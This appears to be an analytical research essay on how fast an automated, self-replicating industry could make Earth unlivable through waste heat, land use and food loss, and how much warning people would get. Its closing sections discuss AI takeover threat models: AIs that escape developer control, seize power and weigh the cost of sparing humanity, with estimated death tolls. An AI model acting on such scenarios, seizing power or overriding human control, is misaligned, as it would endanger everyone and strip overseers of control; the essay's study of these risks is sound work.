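A more detailed model suggests that less heat would be enough. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, simulated the atmosphere in three dimensions. The runaway began when average sunlight rose from 341 to about 375 watts per square meter. The Earth now reflects 30 percent of its sunlight, so the extra 34 watts are equivalent to about 24 watts of industrial heat. Melting ice and changing clouds supplied the rest of the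 warming in the model. Some land surfaces reached about 100°C before the runaway started.

*First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (2023) finds that small reductions in sunlight would not reverse a runaway greenhouse effect once it was under way.

The table compares these limits with a few others. It assumes that all the heat is new to the planet, as heat from fusion reactors would be.

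| Limit | Added heat (W/m²) | Power | Multiple of today's use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's global heat limit | 2 | 1 PW | 56 | 5.8 |
| Deadly humid heat returns regularly in many populous regions | 3.3 | 1.7 PW | 92 | 6.5 |
| Deadly humid heat reaches most people's homes | 13 | 6.8 PW | 375 | 8.6 |
| Runaway greenhouse | 24 to 71 | 12 to 36 PW | 670 to 2,000 | 9.4 to 11 |
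| Average surface temperature of 100°C, by simple balance | 433 | 220 PW | 12,300 | 13.6 |

The first row comes from *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), in which Freitas estimates how many microscopic robots the planet could support. He calls his limit of 1 PW fairly liberal and adds that climatologists have speculated that the polar ice caps might melt at about 2 PW. At 0.8°C per watt per square metre, 1 PW would warm the planet by 1.6°C and 2 PW by 3.1°C, so his limit is reasonable for people who want to keep something like the present climate.

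The rule is less accurate for larger warming because feedbacks strengthen as the planet warms, so deadly heat would probably reach most people's homes somewhat before 8.6 doublings. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) also uses simple models to calculate how exponentially growing waste heat would harm life on an Earth-like planet and eventually remove its liquid water.

The last row is the least useful. Heating the surface to 100°C (373 K) would take a total of 2.8 times the heat that the Earth now absorbs from sunlight, so industry would have to supply 1.8 times that heat. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calls this the "Kelvin limit" and calculates that energy use growing 15 percent a year would reach it in 67 years.

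Their result implies about 440 PW, twice the figure in the table. They appear to start from 255 K, the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates to space, but compare it with a boiling point at the surface. If they started from the actual surface temperature, the limit would come one doubling sooner, or about five years at their growth rate.

Goldblatt and Watson explain that evaporating water raises the air pressure and therefore the boiling point, so the seas would not boil dry at 100°C, and some liquid ocean would remain up to 647 K. A runaway greenhouse would also begin at less than a fifth of the power. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about Nachtrieb and Smith's paper, makes the more practical objection that people could not survive anywhere near 100°C.

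### Why the source of power matters

Solar farms on the ground mostly move heat from one place to another. Their panels catch sunlight that would have warmed the soil and turn part of it into electricity, which becomes heat in a factory. The total heat stays the same. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar power "thermodynamically safe" for this reason, and contrast it with fossil and nuclear power, which add new heat.

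They leave out the heat that solar panels add by absorbing sunlight the ground would have reflected. Bright desert reflects about 35 percent of sunlight, and a dark panel reflects about 10 percent. Where sunlight averages 200 watts per square meter, covering the sand with panels makes the Earth absorb another 50 watts per square meter, while the panels supply 40 watts of electricity. A dark solar farm on bright sand therefore heats the Earth about as much as bringing the same electricity from space would. On forest or grassland, which reflects 15 to 20 percent of sunlight, the extra heat is only 10 to 20 watts per square meter.

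Climate models support this estimate. In simulations that Zhengyao Lu and colleagues published in 2021, covering a fifth of the Sahara with solar panels warmed the desert by 1.5°C and the world by 0.16°C. Covering half of it warmed the desert by 2.5°C and the world by 0.39°C. The simple calculation gives global warming of 0.14°C for the smaller farm and 0.36°C for the larger. With Binder's panels, the smaller farm would supply about 74 TW, or two doublings from today, and the larger about 184 TW, or slightly more than three.

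The models also show regional effects that don't appear in a global average. The hotter desert drew in moist air, so more rain fell on the Sahara and less on the Amazon. A farming region could therefore lose rain because of solar farms on another continent. *Impacts of Climate Change on Photovoltaic Potential in Africa* (2025) cites a study by Long and colleagues (2024), which found that Saharan solar farms would alter cloud cover around the world and so change how much power panels elsewhere could produce.

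Engineers could avoid much of this warming if somebody cared enough about the climate to pay for it. *Thermal emissions and climate change* (2008) proposes solar cells that reflect the wavelengths they can't use, and estimates that white surfaces about a tenth as large as the solar fields could cancel the heating from highly efficient panels. By the figures above, dark panels on bright sand would need white surfaces roughly four-tenths as large as the panels.

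Fusion and fission add all their heat to the planet. A plant that turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity adds 2.5 watts of heat for every watt of electricity it delivers. A nuclear-powered industry therefore reaches each heat limit 1.3 doublings sooner than it would if the electricity it used were its only source of heat. Power beamed down from space avoids most of this waste heat, but all the power the receivers catch still becomes heat on Earth.

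A fusion-powered industry would not run out of fuel before it grew too large for people to live beside. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans contain enough deuterium, the heavy hydrogen that fusion plants could burn, for 15.8 trillion exajoules, which would supply 1.7 PW for 300 million years. Uranium is much scarcer. If the uranium in their table supplied all the world's energy, and energy use doubled every year, the uranium would last about three doublings, unless reactors could breed new fuel.

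A sunshade in space could offset some of the heat. Blocking 1 percent of sunlight would cancel about 1.2 PW of waste heat. Blocking 10 percent would cancel 12 PW, but industry would outgrow the 1.7 PW limit only about three doublings later than without the shade, and crops would get a tenth less light. Freitas argues that giant sunscreens would devastate photosynthesis without helping much at the surface, though this claim seems too strong for a small sunshade.

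### What could fail earlier

Carbon dioxide could become the limit before waste heat does if growth were slow and ran on fossil fuels. Its warming depends on the total fuel industry has burned, whereas waste heat depends on how much power industry is using now. Today's fuels emit about 70 million tonnes of carbon dioxide per exajoule, and every trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. The table shows the warming from an economy that runs entirely on fossil fuels as it grows.

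| Doubling time | After three doublings | After six doublings |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.02°C | 0.1°C |
| One year | 0.2°C | 1.6°C |
| Two years | 0.4°C | 3.3°C |

The figures for three doublings are the better guide to an industry that starts with fossil fuels and soon switches to solar. The last figure would require burning a lot of coal. Carbon dioxide is therefore a serious problem mainly for an industry that doubles every year or two and keeps burning fossil fuels. Even then, the carbon dioxide would be very unlikely to cause a runaway greenhouse effect by itself, according to Goldblatt and Watson.

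Oxygen would last much longer, although automated companies deplete it in Critch's scenario. Burning all the coal, oil and gas in Nachtrieb and Smith's table would use up about 4 percent of the oxygen in the air. Climbing a 350-meter hill reduces the oxygen in each breath by about as much. The warming from the carbon dioxide released would kill people before the loss of oxygen did.

Fresh water could run short sooner. Removing one terawatt of heat by evaporation takes about 13 cubic kilometers of water a year. People now withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometers a year for all purposes, and an industry that cooled itself this way would need the same amount at about 300 TW, four doublings from today. It could use seawater or air instead, though both take more equipment. Water shortages are therefore more likely to ruin particular river basins than the whole planet.

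Toxic waste is harder to estimate. The perovskite in Binder's panels contains lead, roughly 2 grams per square meter of film. If all of it washed into the top 10 centimeters of soil, it would add about 15 milligrams per kilogram, no more than many soils contain naturally. But each film lasts only a year, and if nobody recycled the old ones, the soil would pass the American safety guideline for homes, 200 milligrams per kilogram, in a little over a decade. Copper mining would leave far more waste, since producing a tonne of copper already requires digging up about 200 tonnes of rock.

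People could also lose their food supply even if farmland remained intact. Roughly half of humanity eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, and modern farms need diesel, spare parts and transport. An expanding industry could outbid farmers for all of these even without a physical shortage. Fertilizer takes 1 or 2 percent of the world's energy today, and after five doublings the same amount would take about 0.05 percent. But to keep buying food, people would need to own something of value to the industry or have some other claim on its output. If they had neither, this limit could arrive within the first doubling or two.

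### Which limit comes first

In a solar-led expansion, food usually runs short before heat becomes deadly. If panels cover cropland first, food runs short after 3.7 doublings, when the panels have hardly warmed the planet. If they spread evenly, food runs short after 6.8 doublings, and heat becomes deadly soon after.

If dark solar panels go to the deserts first, heat becomes the first limit instead of land for food. Barren land without ice covers about 28 million square kilometers, and panels on all of it would supply 1.1 PW, six doublings from today. They would also warm the planet by up to 2.2°C. Added to the warming so far, that would be enough to bring deadly humid heat to South Asia and the Persian Gulf while every farm is still in place. Reflective panels would delay the heat, and land for food would again be the first limit.

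In a fusion-led expansion, heat is the first limit, reached after about 6.5 doublings. Reactors and factories take much less land than solar farms. At 250 watts per square meter, a plausible figure for large data-center campuses, industry using 1.7 PW would cover less than 5 percent of all land. The food supply would fail at about the same time only if most of those sites were on cropland.

In most of these cases, industry could therefore double about four to seven times before reaching the first planet-wide physical limit. Moving solar panels from farms to deserts changes the number of doublings more than switching from solar to fusion does.

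### Regions and shelters

Some regions could become unlivable much sooner. Adding 18 TW of solar power, which would double today's energy use, would take about 450,000 square kilometers, slightly more than the area of California. If the panels were all in one place, everyone there would have to leave while 99.7 percent of the world's land was still free of panels. The second doubling would take twice as much land.

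Waste heat can also become a local problem long before it is a global one. If fusion plants supplied 100 TW to factories in a region the size of Egypt, they would release 100 watts per square meter there, about half as much heat as the sun provides. Spread over the whole Earth, the same heat would average 0.2 watts per square meter and warm the planet by less than 0.2°C.

Wind would carry much of the heat away. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) gives an example in which human activity would warm a city's air by 1.4°C an hour if nothing removed the heat. Real cities warm far less than that. Wind would remove heat less effectively from a region as large as Egypt than from a city, because it would have to cross hundreds of kilometers of hot factories.

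With air conditioning, people could survive indoors after a region passed these limits, at almost any outdoor temperature in the table short of a runaway greenhouse. Their animals and crops would need shelter too. *Implications for workability and survivability in populations exposed to extreme heat* describes how extreme heat makes physical work and other daily activities impossible without reliable cooling.

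A person eats about 100 watts' worth of food. If 2 percent of the electricity used to grow food under lamps ended up in the edible part of the plants, each person would need about 5 kilowatts. For eight billion people that is 40 TW, more than twice what the world uses for everything today, but only about 3.5 percent of what an industry six doublings larger would use. Such an industry could easily supply the power to keep everyone alive indoors, though few people would call that ordinary life.

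## How much time would pass between noticing and unlivable conditions

The warning interval is the number of doublings left when people notice, multiplied by the time each doubling takes. Suppose people notice the expansion when panels and factories cover 1 percent of the world's land, an area almost the size of Mongolia, and can no longer live beside it at 50 percent. That leaves log2(50), or 5.6 doublings. Food would run short at 34 percent if panels spread evenly and at 83 percent if they covered farms last, and 50 percent is a round number between the two.

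### Intervals at a constant speed

The table below also covers earlier and later moments of noticing, and the limits set by food and heat. Its columns stand for these cases:

- **18 months:** an industry running on today's solar panels.
- **1 year:** today's production methods, still burning fossil fuels.
- **6 months:** the redesigned production in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*.
- **2 weeks:** roughly the speed of the plastic-film solar system in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, which is an estimate for the power supply alone.
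- **1 day:** the speed of fruit flies, which no engineering design for a whole industry comes near.

| From noticing to the limit | Doublings | 18 months | 1 year | 6 months | 2 weeks | 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land: 0.1% to 50% covered | 9.0 | 13 years | 9 years | 4.5 years | 18 weeks | 9 days |
| Land: 1% to 50% covered | 5.6 | 8.5 years | 5.6 years | 2.8 years | 11 weeks | 5.6 days |
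| Land: 10% to 50% covered | 2.3 | 3.5 years | 2.3 years | 14 months | 33 days | 2.3 days |
| Food: from twice today's energy use until panels have taken 6 million km² of cropland | 2.7 | 4.1 years | 2.7 years | 16 months | 38 days | 2.7 days |
| Heat: from twice today's energy use to 1.7 PW | 5.6 | 8.3 years | 5.6 years | 2.8 years | 11 weeks | 5.6 days |
| Heat: from 0.5°C to 2.6°C of added warming | 2.4 | 3.6 years | 2.4 years | 14 months | 33 days | 2.4 days |

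If people notice when industry is a tenth as large, they always gain 3.3 doublings of warning. That is more than three years if industry doubles every year, and about three days if it doubles every day.

The food row is the most worrying of the slower cases. A doubling of world energy use might convince people that something unusual was happening, but if the panels were going onto cropland first, food would run short less than three doublings after that.

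Consumption would lengthen all of these intervals. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that consumes half its output, and at that rate industry would take more than nine years to go from 1 to 50 percent of land.

The heat rows give the time until industry is large enough to cause the warming, which people would feel later. An industry that doubled every day would have released about 2 × 10^20 joules by the time it reached 1.7 PW. Spread through the atmosphere, that heat would warm the air by only about 0.04°C. Warming the air by 2.6°C would take about six more daily doublings. For an industry that fast, land would usually be the first limit.

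### When each doubling is faster than the last

If the first doubling from today's industry takes one year and the doubling time halves every three doublings, as it would on a typical experience curve, each doubling takes 79 percent as long as the one before. The first eight doublings from 18 TW would take 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6.0, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 and 2.4 months.

Panels cover 1 percent of land at about 60 TW, late in the second doubling, and 50 percent at about 3 PW, early in the eighth. Adding up the months between those two points gives

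2.6 + 7.6 + 6.0 + 4.8 + 3.8 + 3.0 + 0.9 = 28.7 months

The 5.6-year interval has shrunk to 2.4 years. If the speed improves smoothly instead of in steps, the answer is 2.1 years.

This kind of acceleration also caps the time left. If each doubling takes 79 percent as long as the last, all future doublings together take less than five times as long as the current one. People who see industry double in a year therefore could not count on more than five years before it reached any given limit, however distant that limit seemed.

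In practice, the first phase would probably be slower than this. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, energy output takes about four years to double after full automation and about two more years to double again. Those years would give people useful warning, because the economy would change visibly while industry was still far too small to crowd anyone out.

A late change of technology could remove most of that warning time. An industry that doubles every year would cover 8 percent of land three years after people noticed it at 1 percent, and they would reasonably expect another 2.6 years before it covered half. Suppose someone then started building a new kind of plant that doubled every two weeks, beginning at a thousandth the size of the old industry. After twelve weeks, the new plants would still cover only half a percent of land, while the old ones covered more than 9 percent. Twelve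 weeks after that, the two together would cover nearly half.

So the new technology itself provides about six months' warning, but only to people who are watching for it and understand how fast it grows. The example also assumes that robots, vehicles and chips could keep up with the power supply, and this assumption is the least certain part of any two-week estimate.

### Mistakes that distort the answer most

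The estimate of how long industry would take to grow from 1 percent of land to 50 percent depends heavily on how much industry the calculation starts from. Davidson and Hadshar's calculation for Forethought starts from about 100,000 humanoid robots rather than all of today's industry. If the doubling time began at one year and halved every three doublings from there, it would fall to two days by the time industry covered 1 percent of land, and growing to 50 percent would take about a week. Starting from all of today's industry gives 2.4 years, which is the better estimate because experience with robots would do little to make steel or power lines cheaper.

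If the doubling speed stays constant, the same mistake makes people too relaxed. They count thirty doublings at one a year as thirty years of safety, even though about 21 of them only bring robots up to the size of existing industry.

The doubling time of robots is a poor guide to the doubling time of industry as a whole, because robots are a small part of what an automated industry has to build. Shipments of humanoid robots have been doubling about every seven months, and at that rate going from 1 to 50 percent of land would take 3.3 years. World electricity demand has been doubling about every 23 years, which doesn't describe an automated industry either but is less misleading than the robot figure.

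The last common mistake is to assume a constant speed. If technology is improving along the way, using the one-year doubling time throughout more than doubles the estimated interval. Using the two-week figure from the start makes the estimate too short, because it leaves out the years needed to build the first automated industry and develop the new power system.

### Machines that eat living matter

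In 1972, the physicist Freeman Dyson warned that self-reproducing machines, used unwisely, offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle). *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (Freitas, 2000) gives the most detailed calculation of how quickly such a disaster could happen. It considers microscopic robots that turn plants, animals and bacteria into more robots, an idea better known as "gray goo."

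Freitas first asks how fast such machines could multiply if nothing limited them. The simplest one he can imagine has two arms, a small computer and about 70 million atoms. Each arm places a million atoms or molecules a second, so a machine needs roughly 100 seconds to copy itself. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, and 23 percent of that is carbon that could become machines. Starting from a single machine, converting all of that carbon would take slightly over two hours. Freitas gives the minimum as about 10^4 seconds, or a little under three hours.

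The machines would also have to travel. Carried by wind at 10 meters per second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point. With a million starting points spread evenly around the world, they would need 40 minutes.

Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of these machines releases 100 megajoules, so converting 5 × 10^15 kilograms releases 5 × 10^23 joules. By his formula, a planet 4°C warmer than before sheds about 10 PW more heat into space. If the machines release heat no faster than that, they need

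5 × 10^23 joules ÷ 10^16 watts = 5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 20 months. Faster machines would run hotter and be easier to find. Freitas considers 4°C close to the point where climate scientists would notice at once, and concludes that people would have time to respond in either case. He recommends that satellites watch the whole Earth continuously in infrared light.

The 20-month figure roughly holds up when checked, partly because two of Freitas's errors offset each other. Burning all living matter would release only about 10^23 joules, a fifth of what he counts, and at 10 PW that would take four months. But he also leaves out the greenhouse effect. With it, about 2.6 PW would be enough to eventually warm the planet by 4°C, and releasing 10^23 joules at that rate would take about 15 months.

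### Finney's and McCluskey's replies

In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), a mailing-list reply written within weeks, Hal Finney supposes that somebody releases the machines as dust over many months, so that they settle in billions or trillions of places before they start to multiply. No single place gets hot enough to stand out. The first sign is a 4-degree rise in the world's temperature, when the machines are releasing about 5 × 10^15 watts. Holding the planet at the boiling point of water would take 3.5 × 10^17 watts, which is 70 times as much but only six or seven doublings away. Finney calls that "a matter of minutes." Everything would be dead about three weeks before the machines finished converting the biosphere.

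Another participant had argued that infrared telescopes turned toward the Earth could identify the day somebody released the machines. That might work for one release site, but it would not work for the trillion faint ones Finney describes.

Finney's estimate of minutes covers only the time the machines need to reach that power, and the planet would take longer to warm up. By Freitas's figures, heating all living matter from 15°C to 100°C takes about 1.7 × 10^21 joules. At the power Finney calculates, supplying that energy would take about 80 minutes, even if no heat escaped into the air or the ground.

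However, the same delay also postpones the alarm. At 5 × 10^15 watts, the machines would need more than six weeks to warm the air by 4°C, and machines that copy themselves in 100 seconds would have finished long before then. Although his arithmetic is weaker than his argument, Finney is therefore right that a thermometer would not protect people against a fast, scattered replicator.

Peter McCluskey objected to the heat limit in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem* (2000). The machines don't have to convert living things to kill them. They could turn 10 percent of what they reach into more machines and store the rest in pieces, which would let the destruction spread about ten times as fast for the same heat and cut Freitas's 20 months to two. McCluskey thinks the limit should depend on the least energy needed to disable living matter, and this seems right. Ordinary industry can likewise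 end farming in a region while using up only a small part of what is there.

McCluskey also doubted that detection was the hard part. People detected AIDS, wildfires and military invasions early and still suffered badly from them. Freitas's confidence depends on defenders already having swarms of microscopic robots ready to release. Finney thought gray goo could destroy the world ten times over before anyone built the most elaborate of these defenses.

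One of Freitas's own examples supports the critics. He describes airborne machines made only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which run on air and sunlight and copy themselves in about 46 minutes. Starting from one machine, they dim the sun by 1 percent after 1.85 days, which is the first measurable sign, and block it completely about three and a half hours later, after 2.0 days. Finney questioned whether anyone could build a machine from those four elements alone, and hoped that nobody could.

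Freitas's argument is strongest for machines that need sunlight and stay on the surface. He calculates that replicators made from rock and powered by sunlight over all the world's land would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of living things, because sunlight limits them much as it limits a solar-powered industry.

A detector a million times more sensitive would reveal a self-replicating industry 20 doublings earlier. That is 20 years of extra warning if the industry doubles every year, but only a little over half an hour for Freitas's fastest machines. Better surveillance is therefore very useful against an expansion that takes years but helps very little if it takes hours, though nobody has designed a working machine that replicates that fast.

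### What people would notice first

For ordinary industry, orders for machinery would probably be one of the earliest signs. In Binder's model of the transition, machinery and metal production double within months, while power takes years. The share of output that goes into new capital would also jump from its current level, which is about 18 percent in the United States. Even in the versions of the model where people's consumption grows as well, that share is around 40 to 50 percent in the first few years.

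Official statistics would be slow to show the details. The newest detailed American input-output tables cover 2017, so if industry had doubled every year since then, it would now be about 500 times as large as they show. Monthly trade and production figures come out much sooner, as do companies' spending plans. For instance, BloombergNEF estimates that spending on data centers will reach $760 billion in 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

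Robot numbers are easy to track as long as companies sell robots to one another. Binder's model has tens of millions of robots within a few years, up from tens of thousands of humanoids a year now, and nobody would overlook a change that large. But a self-replicating industry would build robots for its own factories, and those robots would not appear in sales figures.

Power use has a similar gap. Grid operators track hourly demand, and companies must apply in advance for large connections. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) notes that a data center can be running within one to two years, while transmission lines take longer. Companies in a hurry would therefore have good reason to build their own solar fields next to their factories, and the power they use might never pass through the public grid.

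They would still need land. A builder has to buy or lease a site before clearing it, so land records could give the earliest local warning. A farmer whose neighbors have all sold would notice before any economist did, but people might not connect thousands of such sales in different countries.

Satellites are harder to avoid. In *Global Renewables Watch*, Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained image-recognition models to find onshore wind turbines and solar farms larger than 10,000 square meters. They scanned images of the whole world from mid-2024 and found 375,197 turbines and 86,410 solar farms. They then used quarterly images going back to 2017 to date each one, and recorded what kind of land it had replaced. The computing for the global scan cost between $281 and $2,014.

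In tests, the model found about 80 percent of the area covered by panels, and the map's global total was about 570 GW below official figures for solar capacity. Much of the shortfall is presumably on rooftops and in small installations, which the method does not look for. Missing a fifth of the panels would delay detection of a large expansion by only about a third of a doubling time.

The three-month gap between images matters more. An industry that doubles every two weeks would grow about 90-fold in that time, and could go from covering 1 percent of land in one image to more than half in the next. Daily images already exist, and at the same cost per scan, the computing for a daily check would cost $100,000 to $740,000 a year. The images would cost extra, but the total would still be small for a government.

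Today's solar industry shows roughly how early satellites could raise an alarm. At 66 MW per square kilometer, the figure Robinson and colleagues use for recent solar farms, the world's 2.4 TW of panels would cover about 0.02 percent of all land if none were on roofs. An alarm set at 0.1 percent would go off after a little over two more doublings, leaving nine before half the land was covered. An ordinary solar boom would also set it off, so someone would have to check who was building the panels and what the power was for.

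Heat can show up locally long before it matters globally. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) used satellite measurements of land temperature around more than 6,000 data centers. Fortune reports that the ground around the sites was about 2°C warmer on average, with an effect up to 10 kilometers away. The satellites measured the temperature of the ground, not the air, and some of the difference could come from replacing fields with roofs and asphalt rather than from the computers. Whatever the cause, the warmer ground can be used to find new industrial sites.

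### How quickly governments have acted

The British response to Covid-19 is a useful comparison because the disease also spread exponentially. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March 2020 that there were several times more cases than previously estimated. The government advised people to isolate and stay apart on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. Its chair, Hallett, says in the *Module 2 Report* that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, or 48 percent of the total.

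The response took longer than the ten days from 13 to 23 March, because scientists and their advisers had recognized the danger earlier. Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month." Experience did little to speed up the response. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week lockdown did not begin until 23 October, even though testing was much better by then and officials had been expecting a second wave for months.

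Damage to the ozone layer is a slower case. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits these gases, and rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by the start of 1996.

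The table shows how many times an industry would have doubled during each of these delays.

| Response | Time taken | Doublings at 1 year | At 6 months | At 2 weeks | At 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First UK lockdown, from 13 March 2020 | 10 days | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Welsh autumn lockdown, from official advice | 18 days | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 18 |
| First UK lockdown, from 1 February 2020 | 51 days | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 51 |
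| Montreal Protocol, from the report of the ozone hole | 28 months | 2.3 | 4.7 | 61 | 850 |
| End of most CFC production in rich countries, from the same report | 10.6 years | 11 | 21 | 280 | 3,900 |

If people notice when industry covers 1 percent of land, they have 5.6 doublings before it covers half. If industry doubles every year and governments take as long to negotiate a treaty as they took to negotiate the Montreal Protocol, they would sign it with more than three doublings left. But if they then took as long to carry it out as rich countries took to stop making CFCs, industry would cover half the land about five years before they finished. If industry doubles every six months, they would sign with less than one doubling left.

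If the industry doubled every two weeks, only a response as fast as the Covid lockdowns would come in time, and a month's delay like that of February 2020 would use up more than a third of the time between noticing and unlivable conditions. If it doubled every day, even the ten-day response would come too late.

Halting an industry that supplied much of a country's income and weapons would probably take longer than imposing a lockdown or phasing out CFCs, unless governments had agreed beforehand on what would trigger action and who would carry it out. Governments could order a lockdown under existing laws, and most people could obey it the next day by staying at home. CFCs were a small part of the economy, and manufacturers could develop substitutes.

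## Whether the expansion would be stopped, slowed or moved off Earth

The warning intervals apply only if industry keeps growing until people can no longer live beside it. Governments might prevent that, though judging by their record so far, they would probably be slow to act. Even if AI systems escaped all human control, they might still leave room for people, because they would give up very little by doing so.

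### The price of sparing people

Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate how much AI systems would lose by keeping people alive in his notes on AI takeover for Redwood Research. He assumes that the systems have acted against their developers' intentions and seized effectively all power. If they cared nothing about people, their industry would kill everyone as a by-product. Keeping people alive would delay its expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Greenblatt thinks this would reduce the resources the AIs could eventually use by well under a billionth.

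The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar guess in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He expected the delay to be closer to a month than a year, and thought people who expect very sudden AI progress should expect a delay of hours or days.

Neither shows a calculation, but the tiny fraction is easy to check. In the long run, a delay is costly mainly because the universe is expanding and carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that probes launched now at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 4.1 billion galaxies, the farthest of them 13.3 billion light-years away. Each year of waiting shortens that distance by roughly one light-year. A small cut in a sphere's radius reduces its volume by three times as large a fraction, so

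share of galaxies lost per year = 3 × 1 / 13.3 billion = 2.3 × 10^-10

That is about one galaxy a year. A month's delay loses a twelfth of a galaxy, or one part in 50 billion. The fraction is similar for an AI that never leaves the solar system, since the sun will shine for about another five billion years, or 60 billion months.

The delay itself is harder to estimate, because it depends on the doubling time and on what the AIs want to save. Suppose they only keep people alive in shelters. Growing everyone's food under lamps would take about 40 TW. If an industry with power P permanently gives up an amount c that it could have reinvested, it falls behind by

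delay = doubling time × log2(1 / (1 − c/P))

After six doublings from today, 40 TW is 3.5 percent of industry's power, and the delay is a twentieth of a doubling. Saving the planet causes a longer delay, because industry has to stop spreading before it has covered all the land it could. If it stops at a tenth of that land, it starts growing elsewhere at a tenth of the size it would otherwise have reached, and needs 3.3 more doublings to make up the difference.

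| What the AIs save | Delay if industry doubles every year | Every 6 months | Every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in shelters, starting after 6 doublings | 19 days | 9 days | 17 hours |
| People in shelters, starting after 3.7 doublings | 3 months | 7 weeks | 4 days |
| The planet, with industry on a tenth of the land | 3.3 years | 20 months | 7 weeks |

The shelter rows include only the power for food, so the true delay would be somewhat longer. The last row assumes that industry can grow as fast elsewhere as it did on land.

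Greenblatt's figure of a one-month delay is therefore reasonable for shelters even if industry doubles only once a year, provided that industry is already large. Saving the planet with only a month's delay would require industry to double about every nine days. But even a delay of 3.3 years would lose less than a billionth of the reachable galaxies, which agrees with his view that preserving the Earth would also sacrifice very little.

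Of the options he considers, scanning people's brains and running them as software would use the fewest resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the AIs have. He counts that as death for anyone who would not agree to it.

### When a month matters

A planner with no rivals would lose almost nothing by pausing for a month, but one with a rival could lose most of its share of industry. Suppose two AIs control industries of equal size that double every two weeks, and one pauses for a month to protect people. Its rival's industry grows to 4.4 times its original size in that month. The AI that paused now has 18 percent of all industry, down from 50, and it never catches up if both grow at the same speed afterwards. After a year's pause, its rival's industry would be about 70 million times as large as its own. If industry doubled only once a year, a month's pause would reduce the pausing AI's share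 to 48.6 percent.

Christiano considers such a conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Expanding a few days faster gains almost nothing for the AIs as a group, but it can give one of them a much larger share.

If both AIs paused for the same month, neither would lose share to the other, and together they would give up one part in 50 billion. They would therefore have a strong reason to agree to a pause, as long as each could check that the other had stopped. Even without an agreement, one AI could provide shelters and lose little of its share. If its industry was already six doublings larger than today's and it fed everyone without the other's help, its share would fall only from 50 to 49 percent. A race is therefore a bigger threat to farmland and the climate than to the survival of people whom at least one AI wants to keep alive.

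Greenblatt lists two other cases in which a slight wish to keep people alive would not be enough.

- **The AI is impatient.** If it values everything 5 percent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay costs it 0.4 percent of what it wants, which is 200 million times as much as the delay costs a patient planner. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would be less likely to take over in the first place, and more willing to make deals with people.
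- **The AI never gets around to it.** Companies and people rarely do a good job on very small priorities that have nothing to do with the rest of their work, even cheap ones. An AI might likewise prefer that people survive and never act on it.

He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AIs would care at least slightly, and a 20 percent chance that one of the three exceptions would make slight caring useless. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that slight caring is enough. After allowing for AIs that care a lot and AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. Averaged over all outcomes, he expects expansion to kill about 30 percent of people.

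People could also die in the takeover itself, or because an AI wanted to kill them. Including those deaths, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. All of these figures assume that a takeover happens.

He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The result depends mostly on the 85 percent. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but thought there was at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AIs would care even slightly. On that estimate, slight caring would fail to save people about nine times out of ten.

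### Whether the AIs would pay even a tiny price

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) disagrees with people who expect AIs to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He argues that AIs would not spare the Earth merely because they could easily do so. If AIs surrounded the sun with solar collectors (a Dyson swarm), letting the Earth's light through would mean giving up only 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sun's light. That is the same share as $77 is of $170 billion, which Yudkowsky gives as the fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault does not give $77 to every stranger who asks, although he easily could.

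A simple hole in the swarm would sacrifice much more than that. Sunlight reaches us from the whole face of the sun, which is far wider than the Earth. At Mercury's distance from the sun, the hole would have to be about 860,000 kilometers across to leave our view of the sun clear, and most of the light passing through it would miss us. It would take up about 1/73,000 of the swarm, and the same fraction of Arnault's wealth would be $2.3 million. Mirrors or a second layer of collectors could recover most of the lost light, but only if someone chose to build them.

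Yudkowsky also doubts that people could buy their sunlight. Trade would save them only if they could use the light to make something the AIs valued more than anything the AIs could make with it. He doesn't expect AIs to be content with a little power either, because a company whose AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would consider that AI a failure and build a more ambitious one.

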